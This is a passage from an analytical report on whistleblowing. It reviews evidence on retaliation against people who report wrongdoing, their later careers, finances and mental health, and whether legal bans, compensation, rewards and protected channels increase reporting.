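The last figure is only 4 people out of 21. Still, disputes seem to be far less common afterwards when managers deal with a problem at the first attempt and tell the employee what they did. In the same group, 12 per cent of part-time, casual and contract staff said managers had treated them badly, compared with 4 per cent of full-time staff. This is one of the few Australian results that clearly fit the power account.

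### Whether going outside causes retaliation

In most studies, people who report to an outsider suffer more retaliation than those who report internally. Managers may punish employees for going to a regulator, or employees may go to a regulator because they have already been punished. The second process alone could produce a very large gap between the two groups.

Suppose 100 people report a problem to their managers, who punish 20 of them. Ten of those 20 then go to a regulator, as do 4 of the other 80 because they are unhappy with the managers' response. A survey a year later would find that 10 of the 14 external reporters (71 per cent) had suffered retaliation, compared with 10 of the 86 who reported only to their managers (12 per cent). In this example, all the retaliation came before the external reports, so none of it was punishment for them.

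Most real cases start with a report inside the organisation. Vandekerckhove and Phillips cite Australian data in which 97 per cent of whistleblowers first reported internally and 90 per cent never went further. Their own study used an advice line's notes on 868 British whistleblowers who called in 2009 and 2010. Of these, 484 had raised their concern at least twice, 142 at least three times and 22 four times. About 60 per cent of the third attempts were still internal. So an employee who ends up at a regulator has usually given her managers two or three earlier chances to retaliate. These callers are not typical, because people whose first report worked have little reason to ring an advice line.

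Interviews with more than 200 American whistleblowers by Rothschild and Miethe also suggest that retaliation drives people to report outside their organisation. According to Vandekerckhove and Phillips, many interviewees had expected their managers to fix the problem, but attempts to discredit or punish them turned them into persistent opponents. On the military base, Rehg and colleagues found that retaliation was associated with external reporting among women but not among men. They surveyed people only once, so they couldn't confirm which came first.

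Some evidence points the other way. Vandekerckhove and Phillips describe work by Smith, who found more retaliation after external reports and gave two explanations. People who go straight to an outsider anger managers by bypassing the proper channels. People who go outside after first reporting internally have usually seen the internal process go badly wrong, and the retaliation that follows mostly continues what they were already suffering.

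The dates of reports and punishments could partly settle whether reporting to a regulator leads to punishment. Suppose a nurse reports drug errors to her manager in January, gets an unusually bad appraisal in March, writes to the regulator in May and loses her job in July. Her letter can't have caused the appraisal. It may have caused the dismissal, but the hospital might have dismissed her anyway. To find out, a researcher would need to compare her with similar nurses who also got a bad appraisal after reporting errors to a manager but never wrote to a regulator.

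Even that comparison could mislead, because nurses whose managers are determined to hide the errors may be more likely both to write to a regulator and to lose their jobs, whether or not the letter makes any difference. Dates can mislead too, because a reprisal that comes before an external report may still be a response to the expectation of one. A hospital may dismiss a nurse because it suspects she is about to contact the regulator.

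Dworkin and Baucus studied 33 American legal cases about dismissed whistleblowers. Employers tended to dismiss internal whistleblowers immediately and external ones after a delay, perhaps because a regulator was watching. But every whistleblower in the study had been dismissed, so the cases can't show whether reporting externally makes dismissal more likely.

### Two people who report the same fraud

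Suppose a finance manager in a government agency approves fake invoices. In one case, a department head of the same rank discovers this and tells her director, who supports her and stops the fraud. In another, a junior clerk who works for the finance manager discovers it and writes to a regulator.

Among the Australians whose reports stayed inside the organisation, led to an improvement and concerned somebody of their own rank or below, 5 out of 253 said managers had treated them badly. This suggests a risk of roughly 2 per cent for the department head. We can estimate the clerk's risk by multiplying the department head's odds by the odds ratios from the regression, then converting the result to a probability.

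| Reporter | Estimated risk of bad treatment by managers |
|---|---|
| Department head: accuses an equal, stays inside, fraud stops | 2% |
| Clerk: accuses a superior, stays inside, fraud stops | 5% |
| Clerk: accuses a superior, goes to a regulator, fraud stops | 20% |
| Clerk: accuses a superior, goes to a regulator, nothing changes | 51% |

The last estimate may even be too low. Among the Australians in that position, 61 out of 81 (75 per cent) said managers had treated them badly, though this group includes people with personal grievances.

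If whistleblowers go outside only because they have already faced retaliation, writing to the regulator doesn't add to the clerk's risk, which is 5 per cent if the fraud stops and about 18 per cent if it doesn't. The truth is probably somewhere in between. The contrast also doesn't show which of the two accounts is right, because the clerk is both easier to replace and more of a threat. A better test would be a department head who goes to the regulator. If external reporting does cause retaliation, her risk on these figures would be about 9 per cent, higher than that of a clerk who reports only internally.

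The clerk would struggle to make such an estimate himself. In a separate Australian survey of about 210 people who had reported wrongdoing, those who expected support from co-workers tended to be treated better by them (a correlation of 0.375). The correlation between expecting support from managers and being treated well by them was close to zero. Brown and Olsen suggest that employees know their co-workers well, but may not realise that a manager already knew about the wrongdoing and had let it continue.

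## Careers, money and health after reporting

Bad treatment by managers can last only a few months or end a career. Studies of the years after a report differ sharply on which is more typical. In one, 84 per cent of whistleblowers said they had suffered severe depression or anxiety, and 66 per cent a severe financial decline. In another, whistleblowers had incomes 7 to 9 per cent below those of similar colleagues and were no more likely to go bankrupt. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers found their whistleblowers.

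### Different losses and different causes

A whistleblower can lose her job, her career in the industry, her income, her savings (to legal fees), her health or her marriage. These losses often occur together, but not always. An accountant might find a better job within a month of being dismissed, while another whistleblower might keep his job but develop insomnia.

The losses that follow reporting are easier to identify than their causes. Annie Norman, a nurse at NHS Highland in Scotland, raised concerns about understaffing and patient care in November 2010. Her line manager then expressed no confidence in her practice. According to the University of Galway, mediation failed, she went off sick, and her employer redeployed her nine times in six and a half years. She got a permanent post in 2018 and compensation in 2021. Any harm to her health could have come from the understaffed wards, the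 strain of reporting, the manager's response or the decade of dispute, and a faster procedure would have helped only with the last of these.

Some harm to whistleblowers is unintended. Protect, a British charity that advises them, cites an Australian study in which more than 80 per cent of whistleblowers had a "collateral" problem such as stress, isolation or trouble with their performance. That is far more than the 18 per cent in the earlier Australian survey who said managers had treated them badly, though some of the stress may have been mild.

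The wrongdoing itself can also harm the health of people who report it. *What determines the ‘culture of silence’?* describes a survey of staff and doctoral students at a large Swedish university who had experienced sexual harassment. Of the 81 who had reported it, 37 per cent had poor mental health on a standard questionnaire, compared with 38 per cent of the 383 who had not. Without the second group, readers might have attributed the first group's poor mental health to reporting. But the survey missed anyone who had left the university, and most whistleblowers are not the victims of what they report.

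Nobody seems to have done the study needed to separate all these causes. It would measure people's health before the wrongdoing began, then compare silent witnesses, reporters who suffered no retaliation, reporters who suffered it, and reporters who also went to court.

### Callers to a support line

The figures of 84 and 66 per cent come from the sociologists Rothschild and Miethe, who published them in 1999. Rothschild told Joshi (2005), in *Whistleblowing is bound to increase*, that she found her sample through a short article about whistleblowers in the American magazine *Parade*. The article ran in the early 1990s and included the telephone number of a support service in Maryland. Nearly 1,000 people rang it, and the man who ran the service shared their phone numbers with her. The study covered 394 whistleblowers and 218 people who had seen wrongdoing and kept quiet.

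| What the whistleblowers said had happened | Share |
|---|---|
| Dismissal or forced resignation or retirement, after an external report | 84% |
| The same, after an internal report | 69% |
| Severe depression or anxiety | 84% |
| Distrust of other people | 78% |
| Decline in physical health | 69% |
| Severe financial decline | 66% |
| Harm to family relations | 53% |

People rarely call a support line about a report that went well, so these shares are almost certainly too high for whistleblowers in general. *The mental health effects of whistleblowing* has the same problem. It concludes that retaliation destroys whistleblowers' lives in most cases, but it draws on its author's work with whistleblowers, which will seldom involve employees whose managers thanked them and fixed the problem.

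### The bill for leaving

The most detailed accounts of whistleblowers' finances are in *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies*, a study by Kenny, Fotaki and Bushnell funded by Britain's Economic and Social Research Council. In 2017 and 2018 they interviewed 58 whistleblowers and surveyed 92, mostly Americans and Britons found through advocacy groups and personal contacts. They accepted only people who were no longer in their old role because of their disclosure, so the study can show what losing a job costs a whistleblower but not how many whistleblowers lose their jobs.

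Of the 60 people who gave their earnings before and after reporting, 40 earned less afterwards, 9 earned the same and 11 earned more. The study also gives an average fall in earnings of 67 per cent, which looks like a mistake for the percentage of people whose earnings fell. The individual changes could average that only if all 40 had lost everything and the 11 had gained nothing.

Kenny and colleagues put the average cost at about £217,000 per person, including lost income, legal fees, health care and other expenses. But 58 per cent of respondents reported £100,000 or less, so the typical person lost much less than the average. Those who had lost earnings had average total costs of about £484,000. If these are the 40 people above, they bore 97 per cent of the total, and the other 52 averaged about £12,000 each. The £12,000 figure may be too low, because 32 of the 52 gave no earnings to compare.

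Legal costs varied just as widely. Of the 40 people who estimated them, 17 had spent under £10,000 and 10 had spent over £100,000. About 71 per cent of those who answered a question about blacklisting said they had been blacklisted, and most of these said they had seen written proof. Those who had been out of work had spent three and a half years unemployed on average. Roughly two in five of those who estimated the time they had spent on their case put it at more than 1,000 hours, about six months of full-time work. Some interviewees settled with their employer because they could no longer afford to fight, and regretted it when no apology followed.

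Kenny and colleagues think their sample may understate the harm, since people in touch with advocacy groups have more support than most. That is plausible for whistleblowers who have lost their jobs, but the sample must overstate the harm to whistleblowers as a whole, because anyone who reported a problem and stayed in the same job could not take part.

### Mental health against comparison groups

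The rate of depression among whistleblowers means little without the rate among similar people. Van der Velden, Pecoraro and colleagues (2018), in *Mental Health Problems Among Whistleblowers*, found no earlier study that had made such a comparison with standard questionnaires. They recruited 27 Dutch people who had taken a matter of public concern outside their organisation, 16 through an expert group for whistleblowers and 11 through a government advice centre. They matched each whistleblower with five people of the same sex and a similar age, education and household.

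| Group | People | Severe mental health problems |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | 27 | 44% |
| People with a work disability | 194 | 34% |
| Cancer patients | 130 | 24% |
| Matched controls | 135 | 7% |
| Physically healthy people | 200 | 4% |

(The published count for the matched controls is 19 people, which would be 14 per cent, but the rest of the analysis fits 7 per cent.)

The gap between whistleblowers and matched controls is too large to put down to chance, but the study had only 27 whistleblowers, so the true share for people like them could be anywhere from about 28 to 63 per cent. The comparison with disabled people is weaker than it looks. The difference became statistically significant only after van der Velden and colleagues adjusted for several factors, including whether people had a paid job, and nobody in the disabled group had one.

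The study's best-known figure is that 85 per cent of the whistleblowers had severe symptoms of at least one of five kinds. *The hidden mental health burden of corruption in healthcare*, a 2026 review, still repeats it. "Severe" here means scoring as high as the top fifth of the general population on one of five scales. If the scales were unrelated, 67 per cent of the general population would have severe symptoms on at least one (1 − 0.8⁵). The scales overlap, so the real figure for the general population must be lower, but it is well above 20 per cent. It is fairer to compare the scales separately. About half of the whistleblowers had severe symptoms of depression, and about half had severe symptoms of anxiety, of distrust and of sleeping problems, compared with a fifth of the general population on each scale.

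About half of them had reported at least four years earlier, and their health was not detectably better than the others'. This suggests that the problems last, but with about a dozen people in each half, the study could easily have missed a recovery. The study also didn't measure anyone's health before they reported. Van der Velden and colleagues think it highly unlikely that so many people were unwell before they reported, and that seems right. But it is quite possible that the whistleblowers who stay in touch with an expert group are the ones who haven't recovered.

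### Following people through public records

Tax, employment and health registers could avoid most of these problems, because they cover people who would never ring a support line. Hardly any research uses them, partly because the Netherlands, and probably every other country, has no register of whistleblowers to link to the others. Edirisinghe and colleagues also found that most studies of the period after a report question people only once. Their review excluded 656 of 1,077 papers because their journals were not on a list compiled for business schools, so it probably missed some medical studies.

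*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) is the closest to a register study. The American False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep part of any money recovered. Dey and colleagues used court documents to identify employees who had sued between 1994 and 2012. They found public records for 1,168 of these employees and compared them with coworkers of the same sex and a similar age who had held similar jobs at the same firm.

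The whistleblowers' annual incomes were 7.3 to 8.6 per cent ($5,500 to $6,500) lower one, five and ten years after the lawsuit. They were also more likely to have court judgments or claims against their property, mainly in the short term. The researchers found no rise in bankruptcy and no meaningful difference in divorce.

These results don't depend on who agrees to fill in a questionnaire, which is a great advantage. But "income" here means the median income of the person's neighbourhood. A manager whose salary halved but who kept his house would appear to have lost nothing, so the true fall in pay could be much larger. Divorce records are also a crude measure of family life. Of the Dutch whistleblowers with a partner, 43 per cent said reporting had affected the relationship very badly, but many of those couples may have stayed together.

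Job loss was common in this sample too, but less so than among callers to the support line. About 45 per cent of those who had first complained internally said in their lawsuits that the firm had dismissed them or that they had quit. Dey and colleagues traced the later careers of 89 whistleblowers on a professional networking site. On average they started a new job after 1.1 years. The new job was as good or better for 52 per cent and worse for 10 per cent, while 21 per cent became self-employed, perhaps because nobody would hire them. People whose careers have collapsed are less likely to keep an online profile, so these figures probably overstate how well whistleblowers fared.

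According to the summary of the research in *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, rank-and-file staff bore most of the financial cost. Careers may have followed a different pattern, since none of the senior managers found an equal or better next job, but there were only six of them.

Dey and colleagues estimate that a whistleblower could expect an average reward of about $140,000, which would more than cover several years of lost income. This average is an 18.5 per cent chance of a settlement multiplied by a payment of roughly $760,000, so more than four in five would receive nothing. Those who were paid waited four years on average.

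### The same people, a grim picture and a mild one

Surveys of current employees understate the harm to whistleblowers because they miss most of those who lost their jobs, while samples of people who sought help overstate it. An invented population of 1,000 whistleblowers shows how much the two estimates can differ. In this example, people with severe and lasting harm are 50 times as likely to contact a support group as people with little harm, and hardly any of those severely harmed still work for the same employer.

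| Outcome (invented numbers) | All whistleblowers | Still with the employer | In touch with a support group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little lasting harm | 800 | 760 | 8 |
| Lost the job, recovered within two years | 150 | 0 | 15 |
| Severe, lasting harm | 50 | 5 | 25 |
| **Share with severe, lasting harm** | **5%** | **0.7%** | **52%** |

Even with correct counts, a staff survey would show that severe harm is almost unknown, and a survey of the support group would show that it happens to most people. Court records would probably show a rate somewhere in between, because people whose employers put things right have no reason to sue. The real proportions are unknown, so nobody can use an example like this to correct the published figures.

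### What helps people recover

All of Kenny and colleagues' interviewees stressed the importance of good legal help, but many could not get it. Of the 48 survey respondents who answered a question about legal fees, 21 had received some help with them.

Being proved right gives whistleblowers limited protection, because it can come years after their employers retaliate. *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010) studied people whose cases had succeeded. It drew on interviews with 26 of the 42 whistleblowers, 22 of them company insiders, in 17 cases that had recovered more than $6 billion in total (Bankhead, 2010). Of the insiders, 82 per cent said that their employer had put pressure on them, for example by dismissing, intimidating or blackballing them (HealthDay's *For Drug Company Whistleblowers, Hardship Often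 Follows*, 2010).

Compensation can also arrive after the career is over. Bunnatine Greenhouse, a US Army Corps of Engineers official who had objected to a wartime contract, left government in July 2011 after 29 years. Days later she won a $970,000 settlement. According to New America's *The Personal Cost of Whistleblowing*, she said that no settlement would make her whole. She went on to teach mathematics at a community college.

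Finding new work seems to help whistleblowers' mental health as well as their income. In the survey by Kenny and colleagues, 24 per cent said that their mental well-being was better than before they reported. Those who had made a positive career change were over five times more likely to say so. Good health also makes it easier to find a job, so the survey can't show which came first. In *Whistleblowing as a Career Crisis*, Hennequin (2023) collected the career stories of 11 French whistleblowers who had lost their jobs, and describes their return to work as a change of direction rather than a resumption of the old career.

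Many people also relied on a partner, friends or other whistleblowers. Some could not do so fully because the law barred them from discussing the case even at home, a restriction that staff of a secret programme would certainly face. Van der Velden and colleagues found no randomised trials of any support for whistleblowers, so the evidence about what helps comes almost entirely from whistleblowers' own accounts.

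### Whether they would do it again

Whistleblowers who describe severe losses often say they don't regret reporting. In the survey by Kenny and colleagues, 71 per cent said reporting had brought them peace of mind and only 6 per cent saw no personal benefit. Brunwasser (2014) quotes several respondents to a survey by Don Soeken, who has counselled whistleblowers. One described extreme insults from managers and colleagues but would do it again. But a government worker advised others not to report unless they were prepared to ruin their careers.

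These answers need some caution because it is painful to conclude that one gave up a career for nothing, and people who regret reporting may not want to talk about it. In the study of bank employees mentioned earlier, those who had been through a whistleblowing case were less willing than others to report wrongdoing in a hypothetical case.

### What a witness should infer

None of these studies is a good guide to what usually happens to whistleblowers. The evidence suggests that lasting ruin is much less common than the support-line figures imply, but that serious loss of income or health is common enough among people who lose their jobs to be a real danger. A witness's risk depends heavily on whom she accuses and where she reports. If she loses her job, how badly she fares depends on her savings, her access to a lawyer and whether anyone else needs her skills.

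She may also be right to give the worst outcome more weight than its probability suggests. If she has £600,000 in savings and future earnings, and reporting carries a 5 per cent chance of losing £500,000 and no other cost, her average loss is £25,000. But one person losing most of what she has is far worse than 20 people losing £25,000 each. Economists often account for this by measuring wealth on a logarithmic scale, on which every halving hurts equally. On that scale, her expected loss is 0.05 × ln(600,000 ÷ 100,000), or about 0.09, which is as bad as a certain loss of about £51,000.

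Mistaken beliefs about the risk matter even more. If she mistook the invented support group's 52 per cent for her own chance of ruin, she would put her average loss at £260,000. Al-Thani and Wright cite evidence that people report less when they expect retaliation to harm them more, and famous cases of ruin presumably make people expect greater harm.

The same arithmetic suggests why insuring reporters could be good value for a verifier. Covering the £500,000 loss would cost the verifier £25,000 per reporter on average, about half of what the protection would be worth to each reporter. This works only for losses that money can replace, which excludes a prison sentence.

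## Whether legal protection and rewards increase reporting

People seem more willing to report wrongdoing when they are insured against losing their jobs or rewarded for reporting. When American states raised unemployment benefits, employees filed more safety complaints. When courts made the rewards for exposing fraud more generous, employees filed about 7 per cent more lawsuits. Such increases are often modest. A law that only forbids retaliation may do very little to increase reporting unless employers who break it face heavy penalties.

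### Four tools

Suppose a warehouse worker wants to report that her manager keeps the fire exits locked. A ban on retaliation forbids her employer from punishing her for reporting. Compensation pays her if her employer punishes her anyway. A cash reward pays her for useful information, whether or not anybody retaliates. A protected channel lets her tell an inspector without her manager learning her name.

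A ban on retaliation won't help a worker much if her manager invents another reason to dismiss her and she can't prove his motive. Compensation may arrive years after she needs it, and a reward usually depends on the case succeeding. A reporting channel won't protect her if the manager guesses that she used it.

Most whistleblower laws combine several tools, so it is hard to tell which works. The mix also differs between countries. *Whistleblowing* (Bigus and Momsen, 2023) describes large differences between American and European law in protection and rewards. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive requires member states to protect people who report but not to pay them. There seems to be no study yet of whether the directive has increased reporting, though one should be possible because member states put it into law at different times.

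### Whether employees know the law and believe it

The argument that protective laws lead more witnesses to report depends on employees learning about the law and believing it will protect them, and on somebody enforcing it. If half of a company's staff have heard of a law and half of those trust it, the law can persuade at most a quarter of the staff to report, however well it is written.

The best test of the middle links comes from press releases by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American regulator of workplace safety. OSHA issued them for safety violations only when the fine was above a certain threshold, so whether a county got one depended partly on luck. *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) compared what happened next in 359 counties between 2003 and 2023. There were no rewards for reporting,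 and the law and the penalties for retaliation were the same with or without a press release, so any difference should come from what employees had learned.

After a press release, tips to OSHA from workplaces in the same county and industry rose by about 15 per cent. That is about 400 extra tips from all 554 press releases, or less than one each, over six months, after which the effect was gone. The rise came mainly after press releases that mentioned OSHA's whistleblower programme and that local news outlets covered. It was also larger when a whistleblower had started the case, which suggests that people need to see a report work as well as know where to send one. Heese and Leonelli cite an earlier survey of almost 4,000 employees in which about half thought regulators were unwilling or unable to act against companies.

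Information had little effect where workers had less protection in practice. The effect appeared mainly in states with many union members, where a worker who complains is more likely to have someone to support her.

The extra tips seem to have been useful. Heese and Leonelli estimate that the tips led to 172 more inspections and the discovery of 845 more violations. They also estimate that the press releases prevented 144 injuries, but this figure looks doubtful. The published calculation uses a fall of 0.48 per cent, which amounts to only one or two injuries. Preventing 144 would require a fall of 48 per cent.

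Telling employees about their protection can also backfire. A hotline notice that promises to protect staff from harassment, demotion and dismissal reminds them that these things happen. *Words To Assure Protection for Whistleblowers Can Evoke Fear* (Hellegaard, 2016) reports that the accounting researchers Wainberg and Perreault found that vivid descriptions of protection against retaliation made people less likely to report misconduct, apparently by frightening them.

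In a statement from the American Accounting Association, Wainberg and Perreault advise employers to keep a plain sentence saying that retaliation is forbidden, drop the detailed list of forms of retaliation, and publicise cases in which nobody retaliated. Their advice fits the OSHA results quite well, since in both studies examples of reports that turned out well seem more persuasive than a description of rights.

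### Bans with and without penalties

For most of the twentieth century, an American employer could fire a worker for almost any reason, including complaining to a regulator. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, courts in most states created an exception for dismissals that violate public policy. It came to cover whistleblowing and claims for compensation after an injury at work. Fifteen states had adopted the exception by 1980 and 42 by 1990. A worker who sued successfully under it could win punitive damages as well as lost pay.

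States adopted the exception at different times, so *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) could compare states that had it with those that did not yet. Adoption reduced workplace injuries and illnesses by 11 to 13 per cent. The fall began the following year, lasted for several years and was larger among unionised employers.

State legislatures' laws against the same kinds of dismissal had weaker effects. Laws protecting whistleblowers may have reduced injuries slightly, but the result depended on the statistical method. Laws protecting injured workers who claimed compensation made no detectable difference. Statutory protection clearly helped only in states with large penalties. An employer who would save $100,000 by silencing a complaint has little reason to obey a law if the worst penalty is having to reinstate one worker.

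This is strong evidence that a ban with real penalties changes how employers behave, but weaker evidence that it increases reporting, because Johnson and colleagues measured injuries rather than reports. Some of the improvement may also have come from injured workers feeling safer claiming compensation, since claims raise an employer's insurance costs and so give it a reason to prevent injuries.

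The federal safety law of 1970 is an example of a weak ban. It forbids employers to punish workers who complain to OSHA, but employers face no fine for doing so. If an OSHA investigator finds that retaliation probably occurred, government lawyers still have to decide whether to take the case to court. OSHA has about 114 full-time staff for whistleblower cases under all the laws it enforces, and it opened 3,352 cases in 2025, according to the legal news site JD Supra. That is about 29 new cases per staff member.

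OSHA dismissed 56 per cent of the 27,921 whistleblower cases it decided between 2006 and 2016. The other 44 per cent presumably include cases that workers settled or withdrew as well as cases they won. Stephen Kohn, a lawyer who has worked with thousands of whistleblowers, told Carrier Management (2022) that he had never advised one to file an OSHA complaint and put the odds of a satisfactory result at about 1 in 100. His estimate is an impression rather than a measured rate, and he chairs the board of an advocacy group.

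Some workers win retaliation cases. An Amtrak employee raised concerns about a contractor hired to test concrete in railway tunnels, and later lost his job. In 2017 OSHA ordered Amtrak to reinstate him and pay $892,551, according to *Employers Beware*, an article by the law firm Orr & Reno. His claim came under a separate railway safety law. In 2024 the Supreme Court made some cases easier to win by ruling that employees who sue under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act need not prove that their employer meant to retaliate.

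Penalties in Europe can be small too. In 2018 British regulators fined the chief executive of Barclays £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. FREE Policy Briefs notes that this was a small fraction of his pay that year, and argues that it showed potential whistleblowers how little British law protected them.

Even a law with generous rewards doesn't stop employers from retaliating. The False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the American government, forbids retaliation, and companies that break the ban risk thousands of dollars in damages. Yet in 79 per cent of the cases that Dey and colleagues studied, the employee's lawsuit described retaliation by the company. This figure doesn't show how often the ban fails, because people who sue are more likely than others to have suffered retaliation.

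### Reducing the cost of losing a job

Unemployment benefits can be used to test whether compensation encourages reporting. They reduce the income workers lose if they are dismissed, without changing which conduct is illegal or how regulators handle complaints. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in American unemployment benefits and found that employees then filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. The increases also led the regulator to find more violations and impose more penalties, so the extra complaints can't all have been baseless.

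The effect appeared mainly at companies with poor employee relations, weak internal controls and little monitoring, where retaliation was more likely. This is probably the best evidence that fear of losing a job keeps real witnesses quiet, which is hard to show with surveys taken afterwards. Any other workplace changes that happened when states raised benefits wouldn't easily explain why the effect was strongest where employees had most to fear.

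The result is encouraging for anyone designing protection, because unemployment benefits replace only part of a worker's pay for a limited time. Unlike a retaliation claim, they also don't require her to prove why her employer dismissed her. A verifier could likewise guarantee a reporter's income without first requiring proof of her employer's motives.

### Why steady reprisal rates don't prove that the law failed

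About 36 per cent of federal employees identified as having reported wrongdoing perceived reprisals or threats in both 1992 and 2010. These figures are poor evidence that federal whistleblower law had no effect.

The main reform, the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, came before both surveys, so we can't use them to compare the periods before and after it. Congress strengthened the law again in 1994, but the 2001 ruling on reports made as part of the job weakened it until 2012. An employee may not have had much better protection in 2010 than in 1992.

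A better law could also leave the rate unchanged by encouraging people with dangerous bosses to report. Here is an invented example in which the law cuts every reporter's risk by a fifth.

| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters with decent bosses | 80 | 50 |
| Their risk of reprisal | 30% | 24% |
| Reporters with vindictive bosses | 20 | 50 |
| Their risk of reprisal | 60% | 48% |
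| **Reporters who suffer reprisal** | **36 out of 100** | **36 out of 100** |

Nobody knows whether the mix of federal reporters changed in this way. Fewer employees saw wrongdoing in 2010 than in 1992, so the kinds of case they reported may also have changed. The figures are equally compatible with the law having had no effect, so they don't show that it worked.

The number of reports is just as hard to interpret. If protection makes witnesses more willing to report, and this deters wrongdoing, there will be less wrongdoing to report and the number of reports may not change. Researchers therefore need a comparison group, or a laboratory experiment in which they can count unreported wrongdoing.

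### Cash rewards

Under the False Claims Act, a successful whistleblower receives 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers. The United States has 12 regional appeals courts, whose rulings bind the lower courts in their own regions. Dey and colleagues studied three rulings that raised the possible rewards or strengthened whistleblowers' bargaining position in settlement talks, and compared the affected courts with the rest. Because chance largely determines which judges hear an appeal, the comparison is close to a natural experiment.

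The affected courts received 6.9 per cent more whistleblower lawsuits. The share of whistleblowers who had first complained inside the company did not fall, although critics of rewards often predict that it will. According to Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019), about half of the whistleblowers in the wider sample of these lawsuits had gone to their employer before the regulator, and those at badly governed companies were less likely to have done so.

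Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41 per cent of frauds in industries where the False Claims Act could apply and 14 per cent in other industries. This gap is far larger than the 6.9 per cent associated with the court rulings, perhaps because it compares industries with a reward to industries without one, while the rulings only improved an existing reward. But industries that sell to the government differ from others in many ways, so the reward may not explain all of the gap.

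Rewards may also deter fraud. Research by Heemin Lee, summarised by Chicago Booth, found that state versions of the False Claims Act and the Securities and Exchange Commission's reward programme can help deter it. The Commission's programme also strengthened protection against retaliation, so its effect can't be attributed to money alone.

Laboratory experiments can vary the reward by itself. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, put 471 students in the roles of managers, employees and members of the public. After some team-building tasks, the manager of each small firm could break the law to double the firm's shared fund. Doing so cost each member of the public money. Employees said in advance whether they would report the manager for this. Reporting cost an employee $2.50, but in half of the conditions it also earned a $5 reward.

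The researchers also varied whether members of the public knew that the lawbreaking cost them money and whether they could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face.

| Condition | Would report, no reward | Would report, reward |
|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of the harm, can't respond | 19% | 59% |
| Public unaware of the harm, can respond | 9% | 40% |
| Public aware of the harm, can't respond | 23% | 21% |
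| Public aware of the harm, can respond | 18% | 57% |

In three of the four conditions, the reward raised the share of employees willing to report by 31 to 40 percentage points. Each figure comes from only about 26 employees, and reporting cost them $2.50 without putting their careers at risk. The experiment is therefore better evidence that rewards can increase reporting than of how large the effect would be.

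In a laboratory experiment, people were more likely to report misconduct if they were fined for staying silent, rewarded for reporting, or simply told to report (Schmolke and Utikal, 2016, *Whistleblowing*). A command costs almost nothing to issue, but students who obey one in a laboratory may well ignore it when their jobs are at stake.

### When money discourages reporting

Crowding out happens when a payment weakens a person's other motives for doing something. A nurse who would report a dangerous surgeon to protect patients may hesitate if her colleagues will think she did it for money, or if taking money makes the report feel like a betrayal.

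Butler and colleagues expected rewards to weaken public approval as a motive for reporting, and found no sign of this. But the reward had no effect on reporting when the public knew about the harm and had no way to respond. The researchers had not planned to test for this. Their guess was that people who knew the victims were aware of their losses already had a moral reason to report, and that the money weakened it.

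Fiorin's *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing* provides stronger evidence because it studied real colleagues, in a field experiment at Afghanistan's education ministry. Employees could report confidentially on whether their colleagues came to work. Fiorin randomly varied whether reporting an absence earned money and whether employees believed their reports could lead to penalties. Offering money could reduce reporting when employees believed penalties were possible, apparently because they disliked being paid to harm a colleague.

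*Hijacking the Moral Imperative* describes an experiment with a similar result, in which some reward programmes produced less reporting than offering no reward. The paper attributes this to crowding out. In *The Incentives Matrix*, Feldman and Lobel (2010) used experimental surveys to compare rewards, penalties for silence, duties to report and protections. They also warned that offering money can reduce reporting.

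These results are compatible with the findings on the False Claims Act. The payment for reporting an absent teacher is small and the report hurts a colleague, while a fraud lawsuit can bring the reporter hundreds of thousands of dollars and usually targets a company. Someone with moral objections to a small payment may accept a large one as compensation for a ruined career. A verifier could reduce the risk that payment deters people who would have reported for moral reasons by describing the money as replacement income and letting reporters refuse it.

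### Channels that lead to action

A protected channel might encourage reporting even without a reward, but only if the wrongdoer faces consequences. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes an experiment in which people were willing to report misconduct when punishment for it was severe and certain, and misconduct fell substantially. Where there was no reporting system or nobody used it, misconduct spread quickly from person to person. The researchers warn that a company that announces zero tolerance but doesn't enforce it may make matters worse.

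### False reports

Critics of protection and rewards argue that both invite false reports. An employee who expects to lose his job for poor work could accuse his boss of fraud, then claim that any dismissal is retaliation. Rewards might lead people to sue on weak evidence in the hope of a settlement.

*Whistleblower Protection: Theory and Experimental Evidence* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) describes a laboratory test of the first worry. An employer chose whether to do something that harmed a third party. An employee saw the choice and could report the employer, truthfully or falsely, to a prosecutor, who decided whether to pay for an investigation. The employer could then dismiss the employee, unless the rules protected him. Some employees were less productive than their likely replacements, so employers had a reason to dismiss them whether or not they reported anything. Participants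 played 30 rounds for money.

In one version, nobody had protection. In another, any report protected the employee from dismissal. In a third, a report protected the employee only if an investigation confirmed the wrongdoing.

| | No protection | Protection for any report | Protection only for confirmed reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive employees who reported a real wrong | 64% | 89% | 80% |
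| Unproductive employees who reported a real wrong | 76% | 97% | 92% |
| Productive employees who reported when there was no wrong | 14% | 38% | 5% |
| Unproductive employees who reported when there was no wrong | 23% | 81% | 19% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% | 79% |

Protecting every reporter greatly increased both true and false reports, and prosecutors responded by investigating a smaller share of them. Multiplying the reporting and investigation rates suggests that this slightly more than cancelled the benefit. If a productive employee saw real wrongdoing, the chance that he reported it and the prosecutor investigated was about 60 per cent without protection (0.64 × 0.93) and 58 per cent with it (0.89 × 0.65). For unproductive employees, the chance fell from 71 to 63 per cent. Employers also behaved no better under this kind of protection.

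Protection for confirmed reports did better, with chances of about 63 and 73 per cent. But it would be hard to use outside a laboratory because real investigations are slow and sometimes wrong. Mechtenberg and colleagues mention a geriatric nurse in Germany who was dismissed after correctly reporting her employer. Several German courts refused to reverse the dismissal, and she won only at the European Court of Human Rights. Few witnesses would be reassured by protection that depended on winning such a case.

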